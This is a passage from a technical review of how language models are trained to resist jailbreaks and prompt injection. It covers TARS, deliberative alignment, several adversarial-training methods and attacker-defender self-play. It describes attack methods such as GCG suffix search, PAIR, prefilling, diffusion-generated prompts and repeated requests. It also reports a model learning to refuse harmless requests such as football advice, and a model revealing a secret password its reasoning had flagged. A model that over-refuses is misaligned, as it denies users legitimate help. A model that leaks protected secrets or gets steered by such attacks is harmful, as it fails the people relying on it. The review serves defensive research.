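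| Injections in email | 57.5% | 81.1% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| Injections in function calls | 90.2% | 99.6% | 92.9% | 99.6% |

On known jailbreaks, the Instant version was slightly safer than the Thinking version in one release and clearly less safe in the next. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2 Instant's lower score partly to judge errors and partly to a real decline on requests about illicit activity. On email injections, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 42 percentage points higher than its predecessor and overtook the Thinking version. The injection tests came from the same data as the training examples, so they are weak evidence about new attacks. Still, scores changed between releases about as much as they did with reasoning on known jailbreaks, and more on email injections. The Thinking version did better in both releases only on function calls.

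### TARS and the collapse into refusal

OpenAI has not published enough about its training for outsiders to separate the effect of reasoning from everything else. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, built an open alternative called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that follows instructions but does not reason before answering.

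The first stage is a light round of SFT. The team used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, to generate four examples of reasoning and a reply for each of 1,000 harmful prompts. The examples were meant to teach the model the form of reasoning and give it a variety of approaches to try later, so they did not all have to be safe. For the same reason, the team used a low learning rate and stopped early. When they trained harder at this stage, the model favored one way of reasoning too strongly, and reinforcement learning improved it less.

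The second stage was to assemble 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The harmful ones came from public collections and from an automated search for prompts that jailbroke the model after SFT. Half of the harmless ones were ordinary requests, and the other half sounded harmful.

In the third stage, the model writes eight replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward is

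$$R = f \cdot \begin{cases} r_s & \text{if the prompt is harmful,} \\ r_n & \text{if it is harmless,} \end{cases} \qquad r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1, \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the reply has its reasoning in the proper format and 0 if not. A moderation tool rates the final answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm, and $m$ is the highest rating. On harmless prompts, $r_n$ comes from a model of human preferences and measures how well the answer does what the user asked. Neither part scores the content of the reasoning.

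The harmless prompts are there to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. Suppose that refusing a harmful prompt earns a reward of 1, refusing a harmless one earns 0.1, and helpfully answering a harmless one earns 0.9. If all the prompts are harmful, a model that refuses everything earns the maximum average reward of 1. If half are harmless, it averages 0.55, while a model that refuses only the harmful ones and helpfully answers the rest averages 0.95.

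Kim and colleagues saw this shortcut in their early runs, which used only harmful prompts. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned briefly about the risk of injuring other players and declined to explain. When some of the SFT examples had empty reasoning, the model learned to skip reasoning and refuse. A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts reasoned about the football question for longer and answered it, though some of its advice on technique was dubious.

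The ambiguous prompts reduced refusals further without making the model less safe. The team also tried using the preference model to score replies to harmful prompts, which gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusals but over a narrower range. Developers would therefore have less freedom to make the model safer by accepting more refusals.

### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning compared

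To find out which part of the recipe mattered, Kim and colleagues trained the same small model in four ways, with the same prompts and about the same amount of computing:

- **SFT with reasoning** imitated eight DeepSeek-R1 examples per prompt.
- **DPO with reasoning** learned from four pairs of better and worse replies per prompt, ranked by the TARS reward, with an added SFT term.
- **Reinforcement learning without reasoning** used the same reward, but the team removed the reasoning from every stage.
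- **TARS** combined reinforcement learning with reasoning.

They trained each version on five mixtures, in which harmful prompts made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Then they tested how well the models resisted four attacks on 400 HarmBench behaviours, and how often they complied with the harmless questions in XSTest. Three of the attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) searched for prompts that worked against each trained model. The fourth, PAP, used persuasion techniques to rewrite requests and was not tailored to the target.

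TARS had the best trade-off between safety and compliance when averaged over the attacks. Reinforcement learning without reasoning came second, ahead of SFT with reasoning. As the share of harmful prompts rose, both kinds of reinforcement learning made the model safer and more prone to refuse, but the change had little effect on models trained with SFT or DPO. The team also tried to give SFT better examples by sampling 16 replies per prompt and keeping the eight that scored highest on the TARS reward, but this helped little.

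These results seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, whose models resisted disguised requests much better when SFT included reasoning. Much of the difference is probably because Hu's team used fixed rewordings, while most of the attacks on TARS adjusted to the model. The models and training data also differed.

TARS seems to reason longer when a request is less clear. On SORRY-Bench, its reasoning averaged 290 tokens for requests to produce hate speech and 457 for questions that call for professional advice. But longer reasoning did not make the models safer overall. Training on more harmful prompts improved their safety and shortened their reasoning. Models that reasoned longer refused fewer harmless questions.

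Kim and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations for GCG prompts and harmless XSTest questions. They reduced the activations to two dimensions and measured the gap between the two groups. The gap was widest for TARS, even though they measured it before the model began to reason. This suggests that reinforcement learning with reasoning also changes how the model represents a prompt. The evidence is weak, however, because reducing activations to two dimensions can distort distances, and GCG prompts contain strings of nonsense that set them apart from ordinary questions anyway.

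TARS also compared well with circuit breakers, a method that trains a model's activations to interrupt harmful replies. On XSTest, the small TARS models had a slightly better trade-off than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with circuit breakers. The team had retrained the Llama model without XSTest questions, which were in its original training data. A Mistral model retrained the same way scored badly because it answered many harmless questions with gibberish. TARS also did better than the original circuit-breaker models in a second comparison, which used 500 ordinary user requests. These comparisons show that a small model can compete with larger ones, but they do not isolate the effect of the training method because the base models and data also differed.

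### What happens when an attack disrupts the reasoning

TARS did best under both the GCG and PAIR attacks. SFT with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning under GCG, but less safe under PAIR.

The reversal probably occurs because the two attacks affect the reasoning differently. Kim and colleagues set GCG to make the model start a harmful answer where its reasoning should begin. Sometimes the model wrote the harmful answer there, closed the reasoning and then refused in its final answer, which a model that does not reason cannot do. PAIR mostly does not disrupt the format, so the quality of the training matters more. The table gives results for the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Reasoning counts as intact if the model produced the marker that closes it.

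| Measure | TARS | SFT with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: replies with reasoning intact | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| GCG: attacks resisted, reasoning intact | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| GCG: attacks resisted, reasoning broken | 83.8% | 78.9% |
| PAIR: replies with reasoning intact | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| PAIR: attacks resisted, reasoning intact | 94.5% | 73.0% |

GCG broke TARS's reasoning in 31% of replies and SFT's in 8%. The figures for intact reasoning therefore somewhat overstate TARS's resistance to GCG. Across all replies, intact and broken, resistance was about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT.

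The way the test counts successes is also a problem. Whenever the closing marker was present, the judge read only the text after it, so an attack counted as a failure if the model wrote harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refused. That makes sense for a company that hides the reasoning from users, but GCG needs white-box access, and an attacker with the weights can read everything the model writes.

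The experiments also tested TARS only on models with 1.5 billion weights and only in single-turn exchanges, so they don't show how it would perform in the long conversations where human testers do well. The team did not aim the GCG attack at the final answer because they considered it infeasible to search through reasoning that can exceed 1,000 tokens. They acknowledge that more computing power or a better target would make the attack more effective, though they expect it would also work better against the other methods.

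### What remains of the original model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a simplified form of deliberative alignment on six small models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The small models learned to imitate examples of reasoning about safety rules, written by teacher reasoning models that were usually larger. The safest teachers did not reliably produce the safest students. Weak teachers also harmed students' general abilities. A 14-billion-weight student that learned from a 1.5-billion-weight teacher lost about half of its score on tests of those abilities.

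The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe replies. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, and many prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply at first drew safe ones more than half the time. They also compared each student with the same model before the training. The two versions had more similar token probabilities and activations on unsafe replies than on safe ones. They infer that the unsafe replies come from behaviour that the original model had learned and the new training had not removed.

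They used this to choose among eight generated replies, picking the one for which the trained model's activations differ most from the original model's. On average, this reduced attack success by 28% to 35% in relative terms on three sets of harmful prompts, and a similar benefit remained after reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test. The selection happens when the model is in use, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip it. An attacker can also exploit the variation between replies by resending a request until the model gives an unsafe one.

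### Whether reasoning is itself a weakness

The main objection to this approach is that reasoning gives an attacker something else to influence. The probability of a reply is an average over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Suppose a model complies with 90% of the requests it judges harmless after reasoning about them, and 1% of those it judges harmful. If it mistakes 2% of harmful requests for harmless ones, it complies with about 3% of harmful requests. An attack that raises that error rate to 50% raises compliance to about 46%, without changing how the model acts on its conclusions.

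*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) cites earlier research in which models labelled a request harmful early in their reasoning and then gradually recast it as harmless. It concludes that the bet on more deliberation is "not fully paying out". In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were most vulnerable to harmful requests posed as questions about history. In one case, both models classed the information as educational and supplied it with a disclaimer, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

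More reasoning can make an attack more effective. Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which one attack succeeded 27% of the time when models reasoned very little, 51% when they reasoned at their usual length, and at least 80% when they reasoned for much longer.

Good reasoning does not guarantee a good answer either. In another of OpenAI's tests, Opus 4 had to keep a password secret. Its reasoning identified the attempt to extract the password and the correct response, but its answer revealed the password. Alignment-Weighted DPO is meant to reduce this kind of mismatch between reasoning and answer.

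Defenders of reasoning can reply that these failures show a need for better training, since models without reasoning also fail, often more. TARS resisted more attacks than the alternatives even when GCG attacks targeted its reasoning, and it resisted 84% of the attacks that broke the format. Shah and colleagues trained models that could still refuse after someone replaced their reasoning with a compliant version. These results support the narrower claim that reasoning helps if the final answer does not depend entirely on it.

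OpenAI has also changed its own methods. By August 2025, it had added safe-completions, a newer form of safety training, to all of its GPT-5 models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still states that reasoning helps its models resist attempts to bypass safety rules, but it attributes Astra's high scores against jailbreaks and prompt injections to robustness training, which uses attacks generated by other models.

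## The view that training must search for the worst-case prompt

SFT, RLHF and DPO all lower an average loss over a fixed collection of prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Adversarial training searches for the prompt that does the most damage to the current model, trains the model to refuse it, and then repeats the search on the updated model. The method is a standard defence against tampered pictures in image recognition. Its main appeal is that developers do not have to guess every attack in advance, because each search looks for weaknesses that remain after the last update.

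Two experiments suggest that much of the robustness comes from the search itself. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemma model with and without the search. Without it, the model became no more robust. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) generated all the training attacks against the original model instead of the model as it changed during training. The worst-case attack success rate against their Llama-3-8B model rose from 25% to 52.5%.

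### A maximum inside an average

Let $x$ be a harmful request and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the set of prompts that an attacker can build from it. Let $H_\theta(x,\tilde{x})$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ helps with the request $x$ when it receives the prompt $\tilde{x}$. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, define the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem. For training requests $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, it is to find

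$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x_i)} H_\theta(x_i,\tilde{x}).$$

The inner maximum picks the worst prompt for each request, and training lowers the average of these worst cases. Suppose a model complies with one of a request's 1,000 possible wordings and refuses the other 999. The average chance of harm across the wordings is 0.1%, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct, even though the maximum is 100%.

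No one can compute that maximum exactly, so practical methods search for a substitute. They take a particular harmful reply $y^h$ and look for the prompt that makes it most likely:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)} \log\pi_\theta(y^h\mid\tilde{x}).$$

The outer update then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^h\mid\hat{x}) - \log\pi_\theta(y^s\mid\hat{x})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

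where $y^s$ is a refusal and $\mathcal{D}_u$ is a set of ordinary requests with good answers. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful reply and the second pulls it towards the refusal. The third keeps the model useful, since without it the model tends to refuse everything.

Because the search looks for prompts that produce one particular harmful reply, it can miss prompts that produce a different one.

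### Why text makes the search expensive

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token suffixes. An attacker can change a pixel in an image slightly and check whether that helps, but can't make a similarly small change to a token. GCG therefore uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and runs the model to test them. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one high-end GPU to produce a single suffix against a model with 7 billion weights.

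HarmBench introduced R2D2, an adversarial training method, in early 2024, after simpler attempts at adversarial training for language models had failed. R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each step, it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five rounds of GCG and updates the model against them. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The 500 training steps took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Optimising eight new suffixes from scratch at every step, at 20 minutes each, would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours.

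GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model had learned to resist the GCG-like prompts that R2D2's search produced, and the gains were smaller against other kinds of attack. When *MixAT* later tested the R2D2 model on 40 requests, GCG never succeeded, but persuasive rewritings (PAP) succeeded on 65% of them.

### Searching through numbers instead of words

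Before the first layer, a model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so gradients can guide the search directly. In May 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues used this in continuous adversarial training (CAT). The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$, with its length limited to $\varepsilon$, and repeats the step

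$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log\pi_\theta(y^h\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $x+\delta$ is the perturbed embeddings of the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. The gradient gives the direction in which the harmful reply becomes more likely. Ten steps were enough, and a version with one large step worked nearly as well. An R2D2 attack takes 2,570 passes through the model, and a CAT attack takes 20. Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that CAT needs at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 over a whole training run.

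Robustness to these artificial attacks carried over to real prompts, at least in part. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. But *MixAT* reports the opposite order on the same two models, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. Both evaluations used only 40 requests, and PAIR's results depend heavily on how researchers run it.

It is not obvious why this transfer should happen at all, because a perturbed embedding usually matches no real word. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a first explanation. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from $N$ examples in its input, and an attacker who changes $M$ of those examples by at most $\rho$ each. After training on perturbed embeddings, the model's error under attack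 is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the embedding step stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. A larger training perturbation $\varepsilon$ lowers the first term, so practice against changes to the embeddings also protects against changes to the input. This is a long way from a chatbot, and the second term does not shrink. Still, CAT lowered GCG's success rate on all six chat models that Fu and Wang tested. On a Mistral model with 7 billion weights it fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, and on Llama-2-7B only from 41.0% to 23.6%.

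Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation further into the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) split the model into an early part $f$, which turns the prompt $x$ into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns those activations into a reply. They train $g(f(x)+\delta)$ to refuse while an attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ to elicit a harmful reply. They perturb four layers spread through the network. The hope is that deeper activations represent meaning more abstractly, so an attack there reaches the unwanted behaviour and not just one wording of the request.

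On Llama-3-8B, adding attacks on both embeddings and activations to ordinary refusal training cut the success rate of PAIR from 14.3% to 3.3%, of prefilling from 13.5% to 6.8% and of GCG from 3.9% to 0.9%. In a parallel experiment on Llama-2-7B, training with these attacks took nine times as much computing as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much.

### Combining paraphrases with perturbations

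CAT searches close to the original request, so it may never reach a thoroughly reworded version. In half of its training batches, MixAT rewrites each request using one of 40 persuasion techniques before perturbing its embeddings. The other half start from plain requests. The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B. The worst case covers these three attacks, three others and the plain request.

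| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases and perturbations in separate batches | 10% | 2.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 7.5% |

Each of the first three training methods searches one kind of change and leaves the model vulnerable to another. Training on both kinds removes most of that vulnerability. Perturbing the paraphrases themselves may help a little more, though the difference between 22.5% and 15% is only three requests. MixAT cost about $11 on this model, compared with $192 for R2D2, and adding GCG prompts raised MixAT's cost to about $80. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*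 (2026) still gives the high cost of searching through tokens as the reason researchers turned to embeddings.

All these methods take a maximum for each request but then average over requests, so a few stubborn failures can disappear among many successes. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change the averaging. Their method, WARDEN, gives an example with adversarial loss $L_i$ the weight

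$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the hardest examples. Take ten examples, nine with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 4. A plain average gives the hard one a weight of 10%, while WARDEN with $\tau=1$ gives it 69%. Zhang and colleagues added this to CAPO, a relative of CAT whose loss resembles DPO's. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 44.1% to 20.6%. The gains were smaller for models that were already robust, and the paper reports averages over attacks, not worst cases.

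### Sampling the prompts that the training set lacks

WARDEN can reweight only the prompts it already has. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that the missing prompts are the larger problem, because models that withstand optimised strings still fail on some merely rephrased or translated requests. They propose Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which generates natural prompts and runs a CAT-style search around each one.

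Let $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ be the worst loss that a perturbation can cause near the prompt $x$, where $y$ is a harmful reply. Existing methods minimise the empirical robust risk, which is the average of $\ell$ over $n$ training examples. What matters is the population robust risk, its average over the distribution $q$ of harmful replies and the prompts that lead to them in natural language:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

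A stronger search gives a better estimate of each $\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$. It does nothing for kinds of prompt that are far from every $x_i$.

To find such prompts, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues used a diffusion language model, LLaDA. Most language models write from left to right, so they produce a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The team gave LLaDA the beginning of a harmful reply and had it fill in the prompt before it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 HarmBench behaviours, tried them on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 most effective. In a separate test, prompts made this way worked on other models far more often than GCG's did, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses many models share.

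The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\substack{y^h\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}\\ x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y^h)}}\Big[\max_\delta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y^h\mid x+\delta)-\log\pi_\theta(y^s\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The outer expectation is over harmful replies from a dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}$ and prompts from the diffusion model. The maximum is the search through embeddings. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the model's replies to ordinary prompts ($\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}$) close to those of the original model $\pi_{\theta_0}$.

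The team also proves a bound on how much the choice of generator can matter. For a harmful reply $y$, let $P_y$ be the natural distribution of prompts that lead to it and $Q_y$ the diffusion model's version. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P_y(x)-Q_y(x)|$, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The proof assumes that $\ell$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$. It also assumes that the generator is faithful, meaning that the distance is at most $\eta$ on average over harmful replies. Then for any one reply,

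$$\Big|\sum_x \big(P_y(x)-Q_y(x)\big)\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\Big| \le M\sum_x|P_y(x)-Q_y(x)| = 2M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y).$$

Averaging over replies gives

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\eta,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk under the diffusion model's prompts. If $\eta$ is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most a tenth of $M$. If $\eta$ is 1, the bound is $2M$, which holds for any two averages of numbers between $-M$ and $M$ and so says nothing.

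The argument therefore depends on the fidelity assumption, which the team supports only indirectly, by showing that the generated prompts are varied and work on many models. The bound also covers the diffusion model's whole distribution, whereas training uses 1,600 filtered prompts. The population risk is an average over prompts, so a rare prompt adds little to it even if that prompt works every time.

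### Mean and worst case on Llama-3-8B

The team tested several versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. "Repeated request" means sending the plain request 1,000 times. "Inpainting" means trying 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. Circuit breakers are included for comparison.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
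| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 60% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 21% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 24% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 35% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 17% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 30% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 10% | 36% |

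Let $s_{bk}$ be 1 if attack $k$ succeeds on behaviour $b$ and 0 if it fails. The last two columns are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{5\cdot100}\sum_{b=1}^{100}\sum_{k=1}^{5}s_{bk}, \qquad \text{worst case}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100}\max_k s_{bk}.$$

With 100 behaviours, each attack's success percentage is also a count. The five attacks broke 4, 13, 0, 0 and 88 behaviours for CAT, an average of 21. The worst case, which counts every behaviour broken by at least one attack, is also 88, so the other attacks broke nothing that inpainting had not. For DAT, the counts were 8, 8, 0, 2 and 32, an average of 10. Its worst case could have ranged from 32, if the successes overlapped completely, to 50, if they did not overlap at all. It was 36, so the other attacks broke four behaviours that inpainting did not. CAT is 11 points worse than DAT on the mean and 52 points worse in the worst case, and the worst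 case is the figure that matters against someone who can try all five attacks.

Inpainting accounts for all of DAT's lead over CAT. Over the other four attacks, CAT averages 4.25% and DAT 4.5%. Inpainting also uses the technique that produced DAT's training prompts, so the test combined new behaviours with a familiar style of prompt. The table shows that training on one broad family of natural prompts protects against that family on new behaviours, without weakening the defence against the other attacks. CAT and DAT complied with harmless questions at the same rate, so more frequent refusal does not explain the gain. On Qwen2.5-14B, the worst case was 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT with GCG prompts and 93% for CAT.

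The two parts of DAT, the diffusion prompts and the search through embeddings, help against different attacks. A model trained only on the prompts resisted inpainting even better than DAT did, but Best-of-N broke it on 88% of behaviours. CAT, which has the search but not the prompts, also had a worst case of 88%, but against inpainting.

Training on more prompts also helped, with inpainting's success rate on Llama-3-8B falling from 54% with one prompt per behaviour to 22% with 16. How effective the prompts were mattered more than how many there were. When the team trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, inpainting succeeded 61% of the time, more often than with one effective prompt.

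### What the search covers and what it misses

Eight months later, Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released DAT models on the same 100 behaviours. The worst-case attack success rate rose from 36% to 47% on Llama-3-8B and from 18% to 44% on Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the change came from PAIR, whose success rate against DAT rose from 8% to 38% on Llama and from 0% to 35% on Qwen. PAIR was also much stronger against the original models, so the new figures probably reflect a better attacker more than a flaw peculiar to DAT. On Llama, the mean over the five attacks rose only from 10% to 11%, because inpainting did worse. DAT was still far more robust than LAT (96% in the worst case) and circuit breakers (98%).

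These results are consistent with the view that perturbing embeddings protects against small alterations and optimised suffixes, and that sampling prompts from a generator protects against the kinds of wording it produces. An attacker can create prompts that neither method covers by rewriting a prompt in response to the model's replies or by spreading a request over several turns. None of these methods included multi-turn requests in training.

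The outer update also has a weakness. DAT trains the model towards a fixed refusal, and the Qwen version learned it almost word for word. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sent it plain harmful requests 100,000 times, 99.66% of its replies were identical. When an attacker supplied the first eight tokens of an agreeable reply, the model no longer refused outright. It usually stopped or repeated itself meaninglessly, and occasionally complied.

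Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which scores the model only on one written refusal and one written harmful reply. The loss does not directly reward the model for recovering from a harmful reply that takes any other course. They prove that two models can have the same loss even though one always recovers from the opening of such a reply and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after each opening can vary independently, which is not quite true of real networks, but the test with supplied openings supports the same conclusion.

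Their alternative, adversarial self-distillation, lets the model write its own reply $y$ to an attack prompt $\tilde{x}$. At each token, it compares the model with a frozen copy that sees the plain request $x$ followed by the same partial reply, and minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x},y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

If the frozen copy would break off and refuse at that point, the model learns to do the same. This lowered the worst case to 8% on Llama-3-8B and 14% on Qwen2.5-14B, although the Qwen model also refused more harmless questions than the one trained with DAT. The training attacks were of the same kinds as the test attacks, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness to new kinds. On Llama, the most successful attack was sending the plain request repeatedly, which still worked for 5 of the 100 behaviours even though training had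 included it.

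## Training an attacking model and a defending model together

Distributional adversarial training generates its attack prompts before training begins, so the defender still learns from a fixed list and can overfit to it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on a fixed set of attacks. The model soon gave almost no harmful replies to those attacks, but it resisted unfamiliar ones less well than a model trained against an attacker that kept changing. Wallace and colleagues describe the same problem at OpenAI, where models overfit to patterns in the limited number of attacks available from human testers, other models and real incidents.

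Self-play replaces the list with a second model that also learns. The attacker earns a reward when it makes the defender fail, and the defender earns one when it resists. Once the defender has fixed a weakness, the prompts that exploited it no longer earn the attacker a reward, so it has to find others. In the min-max problem, the attacker learns to do the inner search for the worst prompt. It writes prompts in ordinary language, and what it learns from one request can help it with the next.

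### One model playing both sides

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles. As the attacker, it receives a plain request that is either harmful, such as writing a program to delete government files, or harmless but similar, such as writing one to read public government files. It reasons in private, then rewrites a harmful request to disguise it better, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious while staying harmless. As the defender, the model sees only the rewritten prompt, reasons in private again and replies. A separate classifier judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. Training updates the model on its performance in both roles.

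The defender gains or loses points for the harmlessness of its reply, and again for whether it was right to refuse. The attacker gets the opposite score. If each part is worth one point, the outcomes are:

| Rewritten prompt | Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
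| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

As in TARS, the harmless prompts prevent the defender from getting the highest reward by refusing everything. Here the attacker is rewarded for provoking needless refusals as well as harmful answers. It also gets a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, so the defender continues to see both kinds.

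A theorem about a simplified version of the game motivates the method. Let $r(x,y)$ be the judge's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, negative if the reply is harmful and zero if it is a bare refusal. Suppose that the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better on average by changing only its own behaviour, and let $v$ be the defender's average score there. The defender could always refuse and score zero, so $v \ge 0$. The attacker could send any single prompt $x$ every time, and this cannot push the defender's score below $v$. So for every prompt,

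$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \ge v \ge 0,$$

where $\pi_D^*$ is the defender at equilibrium. By the judge's standard, its replies to every prompt are safe on average. That still allows an occasional harmful reply if good ones outweigh it, and an attacker can resend a prompt. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

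### What a changing attacker adds

Their main comparison used Qwen2.5-14B, which already had safety training. The first four columns show attack success rates on sets of existing jailbreaks. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over GPT-4o's on ordinary requests.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
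| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and SFT | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and SFT | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

After self-play alone, attacks succeeded between a third and three-fifths as often as after training on fixed attacks, but both methods made ordinary answers much worse. Adding supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the original model's own answers restored the quality of ordinary answers but lost some of the robustness. On DAN, self-play then no longer did better than training on fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues report an average further gain from self-play of 17.33% across all the safety benchmarks.

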